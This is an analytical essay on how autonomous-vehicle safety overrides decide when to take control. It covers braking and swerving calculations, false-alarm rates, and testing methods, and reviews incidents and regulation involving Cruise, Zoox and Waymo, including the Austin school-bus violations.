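RSS is an attempt to put the duty of care into equations. One of its five basic rules, that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, closely resembles Gerdes's position. RSS is meant to keep the car from causing a crash and to leave room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent others from hitting it.

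### Whether the car can still stop

The monitor in the Simplex design uses the safe-stop trigger, so it gives control to the override before the car can leave the set of states from which the fallback manoeuvre works.

Musau and colleagues used a related test on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Their monitor computes the set of positions the car could reach over a short period under the policy's command, and the set an opponent could reach. If the car's set touches an obstacle or overlaps the opponent's set, the safety controller takes over. The test accounts for measurement uncertainty without running thousands of simulations. But it assumes that the opponent keeps its speed and direction, whereas a cyclist might swerve or brake to avoid a pothole.

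More uncertainty makes the trigger fire earlier. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 14.8 metres. If the road might be damp and the car can count on only 6 metres per second squared, it has to allow 18.9 metres. Uncertainty also makes Tsai and Hariri's monitor trigger earlier, because it rejects a command if any predicted state is unsafe. Delays add to the distance the car needs. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, advises that monitors act before the safety margin runs out, allowing for the time needed to sense, compute and brake.

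The table shows the distance from a stationary obstacle at which four of the triggers fire. It uses a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 seconds, the first set of RSS values above, and ten checks a second.

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| *Distance the car needs to stop* | *14.8 m* | *53.8 m* |
| Time to collision | 20.8 m | 41.7 m |
| Safe distance (RSS) | 19.8 m | 71.8 m |
| Safe stop | 16.2 m | 56.6 m |
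| Last resort | below 14.8 m | below 53.8 m |

The time-to-collision trigger fires six metres earlier than necessary at the lower speed and twelve metres too late at the higher one. RSS always fires early enough because its calculation uses weaker braking than the car can achieve. Of the triggers that guarantee a stop, the safe-stop trigger leaves the learned policy in control the longest. The last-resort trigger fires as soon as a stop can no longer be guaranteed.

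### When braking is no longer enough

Mbrice and colleagues use the last-resort trigger for the Ethical Decision Head, so braking handles every ordinary emergency. How often the trigger helps depends on how long swerving would work when braking wouldn't.

Take the usual delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared. Suppose the car can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, slightly more than in the earlier comparison of fallback manoeuvres, and has to move two metres to miss the pedestrian. The distances needed are

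$$d_{\text{brake}}=0.2v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 8},\qquad d_{\text{swerve}}=v\left(0.2+\sqrt{\frac{2\times 2}{6}}\right)\approx 1.02v$$

At 50 km/h, a car needs 14.8 metres to avoid an obstacle by braking and 14.1 metres to avoid it by swerving two metres sideways. It covers the difference in about 0.05 seconds, which is the only window in which swerving would work and braking would not. If the monitor checks ten times a second, that window will fall between two checks about half the time. Below 47 km/h there is no window, because braking needs less room than swerving. So on most city streets, by the time this rule lets the network act, swerving will usually fail too.

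At 100 km/h the figures are 53.8 and 28.2 metres, which leaves about 0.9 seconds. The rule therefore makes more sense on a motorway, where pedestrians are least likely to appear but a stationary vehicle or a fallen load might.

These figures assume a dry road, constant braking, a constant sideways force and a pedestrian who stands still, though someone walking covers about 1.4 metres in the second that the swerve takes. They ignore the room the car needs to straighten up, which makes swerving look better than it is. They also treat braking and swerving as alternatives, though a real car can do some of each at the same time, within the limits of its tyres.

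The more serious problem is that the rule counts braking as a failure even when it would make a collision much less harmful. When the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the trigger fires, although braking would still cut the impact speed to about 24 km/h. On the invented injury curve used earlier, that reduces the pedestrian's harm from about 0.44 at full speed to 0.06. The Ethical Decision Head can't brake. If it swerves, the car has moved only 1.3 of the necessary two metres when it reaches the pedestrian, still at almost 50 km/h. Preventing the car from braking at that moment could be much worse than having no override.

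Braking can reduce the speed of impact even when it doesn't prevent a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car had slowed from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The child had minor injuries.

Mbrice and colleagues could fix part of this by letting the network brake, or brake and steer together. They would still have to test the trigger, because all 200 of their scenarios begin after a collision has become imminent. Their experiment can't show whether the network would take over at the right moment or avoid taking over unnecessarily.

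### Comparing the harm on both sides

If partial success counts, the trigger has to compare harms. Let $S$ be the expected harm that the fallback manoeuvre would prevent, compared with the policy's own plan, and $C$ the expected harm that it would newly cause. The override takes control when

$$S>C+m$$

where $m$ is a margin that keeps it from acting on tiny or doubtful advantages.

Suppose something that may be a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead at 50 km/h, and the policy has not reacted. Let $q$ be the probability that it is a pedestrian. If it is, braking reduces the harm from 0.44 to 0.06, so $S=0.38q$. Braking also creates a 5% chance that a car behind will hit the braking car, with a harm of 0.1, so $C=0.005$. With a margin of 0.01, the override should brake if $q$ is above about 4%. If the vehicle behind is instead a closely following motorcycle, with a 30% chance of hitting the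 car and a harm of 0.5, $C$ is 0.15 and the override should brake only if $q$ is above 42%. None of the other triggers depends on whether a motorcyclist is following.

The comparison also keeps the override off when the policy is already steering safely around the pedestrian, because that plan might have an expected harm of 0.02, while braking in lane might have 0.06.

But this trigger requires predicting what the policy will do, how everyone nearby will move and how badly each of them might be hurt, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes an override easy to verify. A sensible compromise might be to use the safe-stop trigger for braking and compare harms only before a swerve, because swerving moves danger onto someone else.

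### Counting false alarms

Emergencies are rare and a car checks its trigger constantly, so even an accurate trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose that a car

- meets one real emergency every 100,000 km,
- averages 40 km/h,
- checks its trigger ten times a second, and
- gets one false alarm per million checks.

These inputs are hypothetical. Driving 100,000 km at that speed takes 2,500 hours, or 9 million seconds, during which the car makes 90 million checks. That gives about 90 false overrides for each real emergency. Someone who spends an hour a day in the car would experience a false override about once a month.

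The sum treats each check as independent, but a plastic bag mistaken for a child is usually mistaken for several checks in a row, so the 90 false alarms might amount to far fewer separate stops. For the same reason, requiring three positive checks in a row removes momentary errors but not longer ones like the bag. It also delays the override by 0.2 seconds, which raises the impact speed from 24 to 34 km/h in the scene with the pedestrian 12 metres ahead.

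Ninety false alarms for each correct override may still be acceptable if the car brakes but unacceptable if it swerves. If one correct override reduces the pedestrian's harm by 0.38, braking does more good than harm as long as each needless stop causes less than about 0.004 of expected harm, or one serious injury in 240 stops. But if a needless swerve has a 2% chance of hitting someone with a harm of 0.4, ninety of them cause 0.72 of expected harm, which is more than a single perfect rescue can prevent.

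### Injuries from needless braking

The US regulator NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise's cars and found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these crashes, or one per roughly 1,900 hard-braking events, injured a vulnerable road user, meaning someone such as a cyclist or motorcyclist who has no vehicle body for protection.

At that rate, 90 stops would injure about 0.05 people, well below the 0.38 in the example. But NHTSA counted every stop above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total includes stops that may have prevented a collision. Needless stops are probably more dangerous than average, because a driver behind who sees no hazard doesn't expect the car ahead to brake. The injury count also covers only reported crashes, so it leaves out injuries from braking alone, such as a passenger's sprained neck.

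In its recall, Cruise said its cars could brake unexpectedly because the software mispredicted the path of somebody following closely, lost sensor precision at short range, or responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise disputed the need for a recall but agreed to one to end the investigation. The company said earlier updates had already made unexpected braking much less likely.

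Zoox had similar trouble with a fleet of 258 vehicles. NHTSA (2025) found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the car might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crossing. Braking for a motorcyclist closing in from behind makes a collision more likely, so a trigger meant to protect vulnerable people can injure them.

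People inside the cars get hurt too. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries across Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, and says Zoox's test drivers were still complaining of hard braking in July 2026. Both articles draw on the TechCrunch investigation described earlier, so they don't independently confirm it. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the increase doesn't show that the braking got worse.

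Some false alarms come from the car's own failures. Engadget reported that, according to Zoox contractors, the company's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. Other stops are hard to classify. The newsletter Understanding AI described a Waymo in Phoenix that braked for a cat but hit it anyway. Several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other. No person was hurt, and the cat ran off. Whether the stop was a false alarm depends on how much risk to the drivers behind the Waymo is justified to avoid hitting a cat.

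### Why the condition is so hard to write down

All five triggers depend on the perception system, which may itself have failed. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, it calculates an infinite time to collision, a clear gap and zero expected harm, so the override stays off and the learned policy keeps driving. Smaller errors also matter. At 50 km/h the safe-stop trigger fires at 16.2 metres, so if the car overestimates the distance by a metre and a half, the trigger fires just too late.

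Much of the formal work doesn't address this problem. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) assumes that a separate module has already solved perception. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), which checks planned paths against traffic law, assumes that the sensor data are accurate. Giving the override its own sensor, as *Synergistic Simplex* does with lidar, protects it against faults in the learned detector but doesn't help when a parked van hides a pedestrian from every sensor on the car.

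Setting the condition would require a moral decision even if the car's perception were perfect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this about their own formula. If $b_{\text{front}}$ is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and traffic can't flow normally. If $b_{\text{front}}$ is low, the car follows closely and will sometimes hit a vehicle that brakes harder than expected. They argue that regulators should set such values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. The margin $m$ involves the same kind of choice. With $m=0.01$, the override does nothing when the policy exposes a pedestrian to an avoidable one-in-a-hundred chance of serious injury. Engineers can't discover a correct value for $m$ by testing, and the same is true of the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner.

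The third difficulty is that a trigger for emergencies does not cover the earlier choices that led to them, such as passing the parked cars at 50 km/h instead of 40. An expected-harm trigger could in principle fire before anyone appears and slow the car down. Suppose somebody steps out 12 metres ahead on one in 100,000 passes. Slowing to 40 km/h then prevents $0.06\div 100{,}000$, or 0.0000006, of expected harm per pass. Any margin large enough to prevent false alarms will also stop the trigger from firing for a reduction this small, even though it adds up to six serious injuries over ten million passes by a large fleet.

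The safe-stop trigger has a similar weakness unless it accounts for people the car can't see. If it assumed that someone might emerge from every gap, it would limit the speed correctly, but the override would be in control for much of every city journey and would effectively become the driving policy. RSS includes a rule to be careful where visibility is limited, and Bozga and Sifakis build caution into ordinary driving, with controllers that slow the car in a potentially risky situation and then accelerate out of it. Both approaches place the decision to slow down well before the emergency, when an ethical cost or human comparisons can also influence it.

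### Breaking a rule when nobody is about to crash

An override is sometimes needed even when no collision is imminent. For example, an ambulance may come up behind a self-driving car on a narrow street, where the car can let it through only by crossing a solid centre line into an empty lane. All five triggers stay off because nobody is in the car's path, even though someone the car has never detected is waiting for the ambulance.

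This problem has already occurred on real roads. The Dallas Observer (2026) reported that on 1 March 2026, around the time of a mass shooting in Austin, a video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene. It is unclear from the report whether the Waymo could have cleared the way by crossing a line on the road.

An expected-harm calculation would favour moving out of the ambulance's way if it included the patient. Suppose a 30-second delay raises the patient's chance of dying by half a percentage point, or 0.005, while crossing into a lane that is clear for 150 metres carries an expected harm of 0.0001. Moving would then prevent fifty times as much expected harm as it causes. But the car can't detect whether the ambulance is carrying a patient, so someone has to program in a value for letting it pass.

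Writing the exception as a rule is easier. The car may cross the line if

- an emergency vehicle with its siren or lights on is behind it and blocked,
- it can't make enough room within its own lane,
- the oncoming lane is clear for long enough to move over and return, and
- nobody is in the space it would enter.

*REDriver* shows that software can enforce conditions like these. Sun and colleagues write traffic laws in a logic that describes events over time. In their version of a Chinese law, a car within two metres of the stop line at a red light must slow almost to a halt within three seconds. A car turning right must instead start moving, provided no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres. The system calculates how close a planned path comes to breaking a rule and intervenes before the car breaks it. It chooses the change that improves compliance most for its size, so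 it might adjust the planned speed slightly where a cruder override would make an emergency stop. On the open-source driving system Apollo, it significantly reduced violations of Chinese traffic law.

The same precision can stop the car from making way for the ambulance. If the legal rules contain no exception for this, an override that enforces them will pull the car back into its lane whenever the learned policy steers out of it. Laws also differ on what a driver may do to make way. Gerdes's principle allows rule-breaking only to avoid a collision, so it wouldn't permit leaving the lane unless the law did. The framework based on expert interviews could count the ambulance as a good reason to leave the lane.

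This kind of exception probably works better as a permission than as an override. It would suspend the rule against crossing the line while the four conditions hold and let the learned policy choose the path. Steering into an oncoming lane at walking pace is ordinary driving and doesn't require an emergency controller. The exception wouldn't cover every case, though. A police officer may wave the car through a red light, or a fallen tree may block its lane. Each new exception adds another chance that the car will mistake a different situation for the one the exception was written for.

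### Learned triggers and estimates of uncertainty

Since engineers can't list every dangerous situation, many researchers want the car to learn when its policy is likely to fail. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One is *out-of-distribution detection*, which looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. Another trains a second network to predict the policy's mistakes. The paper's own monitor is for driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a path. It checks whether the path matches the reasoning, so it should catch a model that writes that it will yield to a cyclist and then plans to accelerate. But it can miss a collision if the reasoning doesn't mention the cyclist, because a path that hits her can still match the reasoning.

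Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. Out-of-distribution detection could well flag an elephant on the road, but it might also flag a carnival procession that the car only needs to follow slowly. A pedestrian stepping out between parked cars is dangerous but familiar. Some systems therefore use unfamiliarity only as a first filter. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one such system, AESOP, which compares the current scene with past experience and then has a large language model choose the fallback. If that choice takes a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

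Other work adjusts the trigger to the circumstances. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies its safety threshold with traffic density and signs that conditions have changed. The paper acknowledges that these are simple stand-ins for uncertainty, and its theory assumes that a workable fallback action always exists. It also warns that a safety layer can create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* suggests learned functions that estimate how close the car is to becoming unsafe. This would be a learned version of the safe-stop trigger, which could handle more complicated scenes but would lose the proof.

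A supervisor can improve a driving model's benchmark score without ever triggering its override, so a good score doesn't show that the trigger works. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added a supervisor with two switching conditions to a driving model, but neither condition was met in the tests. The supervisor's entire effect came from a separate limit on steering and throttle that applied during normal driving.

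Several recent systems instead trigger the override when the policy has no acceptable plan left. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car follows a recovery path only after the path has passed a safety check, and the policy regains control once one of its own proposals passes. If nothing passes, the car brakes. Braking hasn't passed the check either, so in the hardest situations the car relies on a response with less assurance than the recovery paths. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives an ordered list of responses to the same situation: a certified stop, a short reverse to the last state that offered an acceptable action, a wider search for plans, and a call to a human operator. Reversing might suit a robot in an empty corridor, but the Cruise collision shows why a car shouldn't move until it has located everyone nearby. The paper also recommends that researchers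 report the fallback rate alongside the collision rate, because a system that stops constantly can look very safe.

Learned triggers may be most useful for mild responses. If an uncertain trigger only slows the car from 50 to 40 km/h for three seconds, each false alarm delays the passengers by about 0.6 seconds, ignoring the time spent changing speed, and is unlikely to hurt anyone. An error rate of one in every thousand checks could then be acceptable, even though it is a thousand times the rate in the earlier example. That rate would produce 90,000 false alarms in 100,000 km, or roughly one per kilometre, and add about 15 hours to 2,500 hours of driving. Hard braking at the same false-alarm rate would be intolerable, so it would still need a much stricter condition.

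## Testing the values and the override before and after release

Developers can't tell from a crash rate whether the override's trigger is strict enough, because the rate combines several kinds of mistake. Suppose two self-driving cars each have one injury crash per million kilometres. One keeps braking hard for shadows, and other drivers hit it from behind, so it needs a stricter trigger. The other passes cyclists too closely and needs different values. Developers therefore have to test separately whether the car ranks outcomes as they intended, whether the override takes control at the right moments, and whether its fallback manoeuvre helps.

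### Changing one feature at a time

To test the values, engineers can run the car through pairs of scenes that differ in one feature. The car's choice should change if they meant that feature to matter and stay the same if they meant it to be irrelevant.

Suppose the car should ignore gender. Engineers build 1,000 scenes and run each one twice, once with a man and once with a woman who stands and moves identically. The car's manoeuvre differs in 40 pairs. These differences could be accidental, because in some scenes two manoeuvres score almost equally and any small change can decide between them. But accidental differences should favour men and women about equally often. If the car gives the woman more room in 31 of the 40 pairs and the man more room in 9, it probably has a preference, since chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tests.

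These scenes should pass through the car's cameras as well as its planner. A planner that receives no information about clothing can still brake late for someone in a dark coat, because the detector found that person late. Engineers can check this by giving the planner everyone's true positions and running the pair again. If the difference in braking disappears, the fault is in detection.

Age needs a more careful test because a car may use it to predict how someone will move, but in Germany it may not use it to decide whose life to save. Engineers can replace an adult with a child in the test while giving the planner the same predicted path for both. If the car still behaves differently, age is affecting its choice in some other way, perhaps through its estimate of injury.

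When a feature is supposed to matter, engineers also need to know how much it matters. In the slow cyclist example, they can vary how long the car has to wait before it can pass wide. If it waits when the delay is 4 seconds but squeezes past when the delay is 8, the longest it will wait is somewhere between the two. Two companies could both truthfully claim that their cars consider cyclists, even if one car would wait at most 2 seconds and the other 20.

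### Replaying near misses and ordinary driving

Engineers can test the trigger by feeding it recorded sensor data and noting when it would have fired. They can use recordings of near collisions to measure how many emergencies it misses, and recordings of ordinary driving to measure how often it fires needlessly. Firing too late for the fallback manoeuvre to work should count as a miss. Several firings within a few seconds should usually count as one override.

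These invented results compare two settings of one trigger:

| Setting | Near misses caught, out of 400 | Needless overrides per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 392 | 90 |
| Late | 340 | 6 |

If a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 km, it meets 100 in 10 million km. Over that distance, the early setting catches 13 more emergencies but causes 8,400 more needless overrides, or about 650 for each extra emergency caught. If catching an emergency prevents an average of 0.38 serious injuries, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation, the early setting is better only if needless overrides cause fewer than about one serious injury per 1,700.

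Testing the override's trigger on recorded driving requires someone to decide which moments were dangerous. If a car passed a cyclist at 30 centimetres and nothing happened, the recording looks like ordinary driving, and a trigger that fired there would seem to have raised a false alarm. Engineers can avoid some of these errors by labelling moments by how much room the car left. They also need recordings from outside the car, such as street camera footage, because the car's own data will not include a pedestrian its sensors missed.

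### Running the same moment with and without the override

Engineers need a simulator to test whether the fallback manoeuvre helped, because a replayed recording stops being realistic as soon as the car does something different. They start the simulation at the moment the trigger fires and run the scene once with the policy's plan and once with the fallback manoeuvre. They then repeat both runs many times, varying how other people react but using the same set of reactions for both.

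The results should list each person's harm separately. In an earlier example, braking in lane reduced the pedestrian's expected harm from 0.44 to 0.06 but raised a closely following motorcyclist's from 0 to 0.15. The override reduced the total from 0.44 to 0.21, but a single average would not show the new danger to the motorcyclist.

Waymo made this kind of comparison after one of its cars hit the child in Santa Monica. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports the company's claim, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h, compared with under 10 km/h for the Waymo car.

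If the model is right, this comparison is good evidence for the car's braking. But it starts when the child appears, and the car was already travelling at about 27 km/h. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the car was within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have gone more slowly. NHTSA is also investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools, which this comparison can't show.

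### What simulators and benchmarks miss

Simulated people do only what their programmers or training data allow, so they can make an aggressive driving policy look safe. The recorded pedestrians used to train EthicAR could have the same effect. Simulated cameras may also miss the glare or dirt that causes a real detector to fail. Developers can check some of the simulator's predictions on a test track. If it predicts that the car will hit a dummy at 24 km/h and the car hits the dummy at 29 km/h, they know the simulator's braking or delay is wrong. They can't check a frightened cyclist's reactions in the same way.

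Yang and colleagues name three further limits of published benchmarks: saturation, coarse measures of closed-loop driving and a shortage of tests on real vehicles. A benchmark is *saturated* when most good systems score near the top, so it no longer separates them. A *closed-loop* test is more realistic because the car's actions affect what happens next, but its measures can be coarse. The share of routes completed, for example, doesn't record how closely the car passed people.

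An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a benchmark scores 1,000 scenes from 0 to 100, and a cyclist appears in 20 of them. A policy that endangers the cyclist in 10 of those scenes, and scores 0 on each, loses only one point from its average. Another company's policy could gain that point by driving more smoothly.

Yang and colleagues also note that some researchers use benchmark scores directly as rewards in training. The score is then weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to raise it. A developer who trains on an ethical cost has the same problem if the only test is whether that cost went down. Paired scenes written by someone else would be a better test.

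### How far a car must drive without an error

Simulations can't replace driving on real roads, but rare errors take a very long distance to rule out. If wrong overrides happen independently at an average rate of $r$ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

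$$e^{-rn}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a fleet has to drive 30 million km without a wrong override to show, with 95% confidence, that wrong overrides happen less than once per 10 million km. A thousand cars that each cover 300 km a day would take 100 days. If one wrong override happens along the way, the fleet needs about 47 million km in total.

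For severe outcomes, the test distances become impractical. Showing that wrong overrides seriously injure someone less than once per billion kilometres would take 3 billion kilometres of driving without such an injury. That is almost seven times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

The rule also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Developers can't infer much about driving in a city centre from kilometres driven on quiet suburban streets, and a software update can introduce an error that the old version didn't have. Developers can reuse some of the earlier evidence after an update only if they show that the update has little effect on the car's behaviour, for example by rerunning all the paired scenes and replays.

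### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 82% |
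| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

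In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash much less often. The analyses aren't fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports it has to file. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

Two self-driving fleets can prevent the same number of injuries but distribute the remaining risk very differently. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 800 people in cars and 200 cyclists. One fleet would cut these figures to 100 and 150, and another would cut them to 220 and 30. Both would reduce total injuries by 75%, but the first would injure five times as many cyclists as the second.

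Waymo's figures show no sign of such a shift. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists work out to about 20% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and about 13% of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes between vehicles account for 17% of the expected injury crashes but almost half of Waymo's, although their number was also lower than expected, at 88 rather than 169. Hard braking may have caused some of them, but the published counts don't show which vehicle ran into which.

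Waymo records only the worst injury in each crash, so its totals don't show whether the victim was its passenger or the driver behind. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when two other vehicles collide while avoiding a Waymo that swerved. The human figures leave out the same kind of crash, so the comparison is fair, but it misses injuries that a badly chosen swerve could cause. Crash statistics also don't include cases where a car frightens a cyclist without touching her.

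### The school buses in Austin

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a school bus displays its signals. Waymo reported no collisions in these violations.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the fault involved a software feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Some cars stopped or slowed for a bus, but the software then classified them as blocking the bus, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature already existed, but the fault first appeared in a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

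This was a mistake in ranking as well as in prediction, because the car ranked keeping out of the bus's way above standing still for children. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. Engineers could have looked for the fault with a paired test, showing the car the same bus with its stop arm folded and extended, then adding traffic that made the car seem to be in the way. With the arm extended, the car should stay still in every version. The history also shows why engineers should repeat such tests after changing a different component.

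NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company about 19 violations that the school district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson, and that at least four violations occurred after the update.

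One later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

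Changing the software's priorities alone couldn't have prevented this violation, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer. Developers therefore have to test the car and its remote assistants together. They could give the car a clear view of an extended stop arm, send it a false "No", and check whether it stays stopped and resends its question. Waiting a few more seconds would usually be much less dangerous than driving past children.

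Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

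*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation can happen without a citation, and the cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer. If Waymo published how many stopped buses its cars had met, the rule of three could give an upper limit on the violation rate. For example, after 1,500 encounters without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500.

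Waymo's safety chief also said he was confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. The cars may well do better, but human drivers also meet far more buses, so comparing total violations can't show whether he is right.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for countries to recognize each other's approvals.

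An official of the responsible working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, but the January date comes from a named official.

The rules require manufacturers to produce a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, and they must record safety data, monitor the cars after release and report on their performance. WAM adds that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

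The rules rely on these processes more than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This suits a technology that changes every few weeks, and no fixed set of test scenes could cover every street. But it gives approval authorities a lot of discretion over what evidence is enough. A manufacturer's safety case could include paired scenes, counts of missed and needless overrides, and comparisons with and without the override. An authority that cares about how a car shares risk will probably have to ask for them. A car could plausibly match a competent human driver overall while passing cyclists as closely as competent drivers do.

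American practice relies more on oversight after release. Companies report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and seek a recall, as it did with Cruise after the pedestrian collision. In Austin, Waymo's own monitoring found the first school-bus violation linked to the defect, but cameras on the buses recorded the violations that the district reported to police. Cyclists usually have no such camera to record a car passing too closely.
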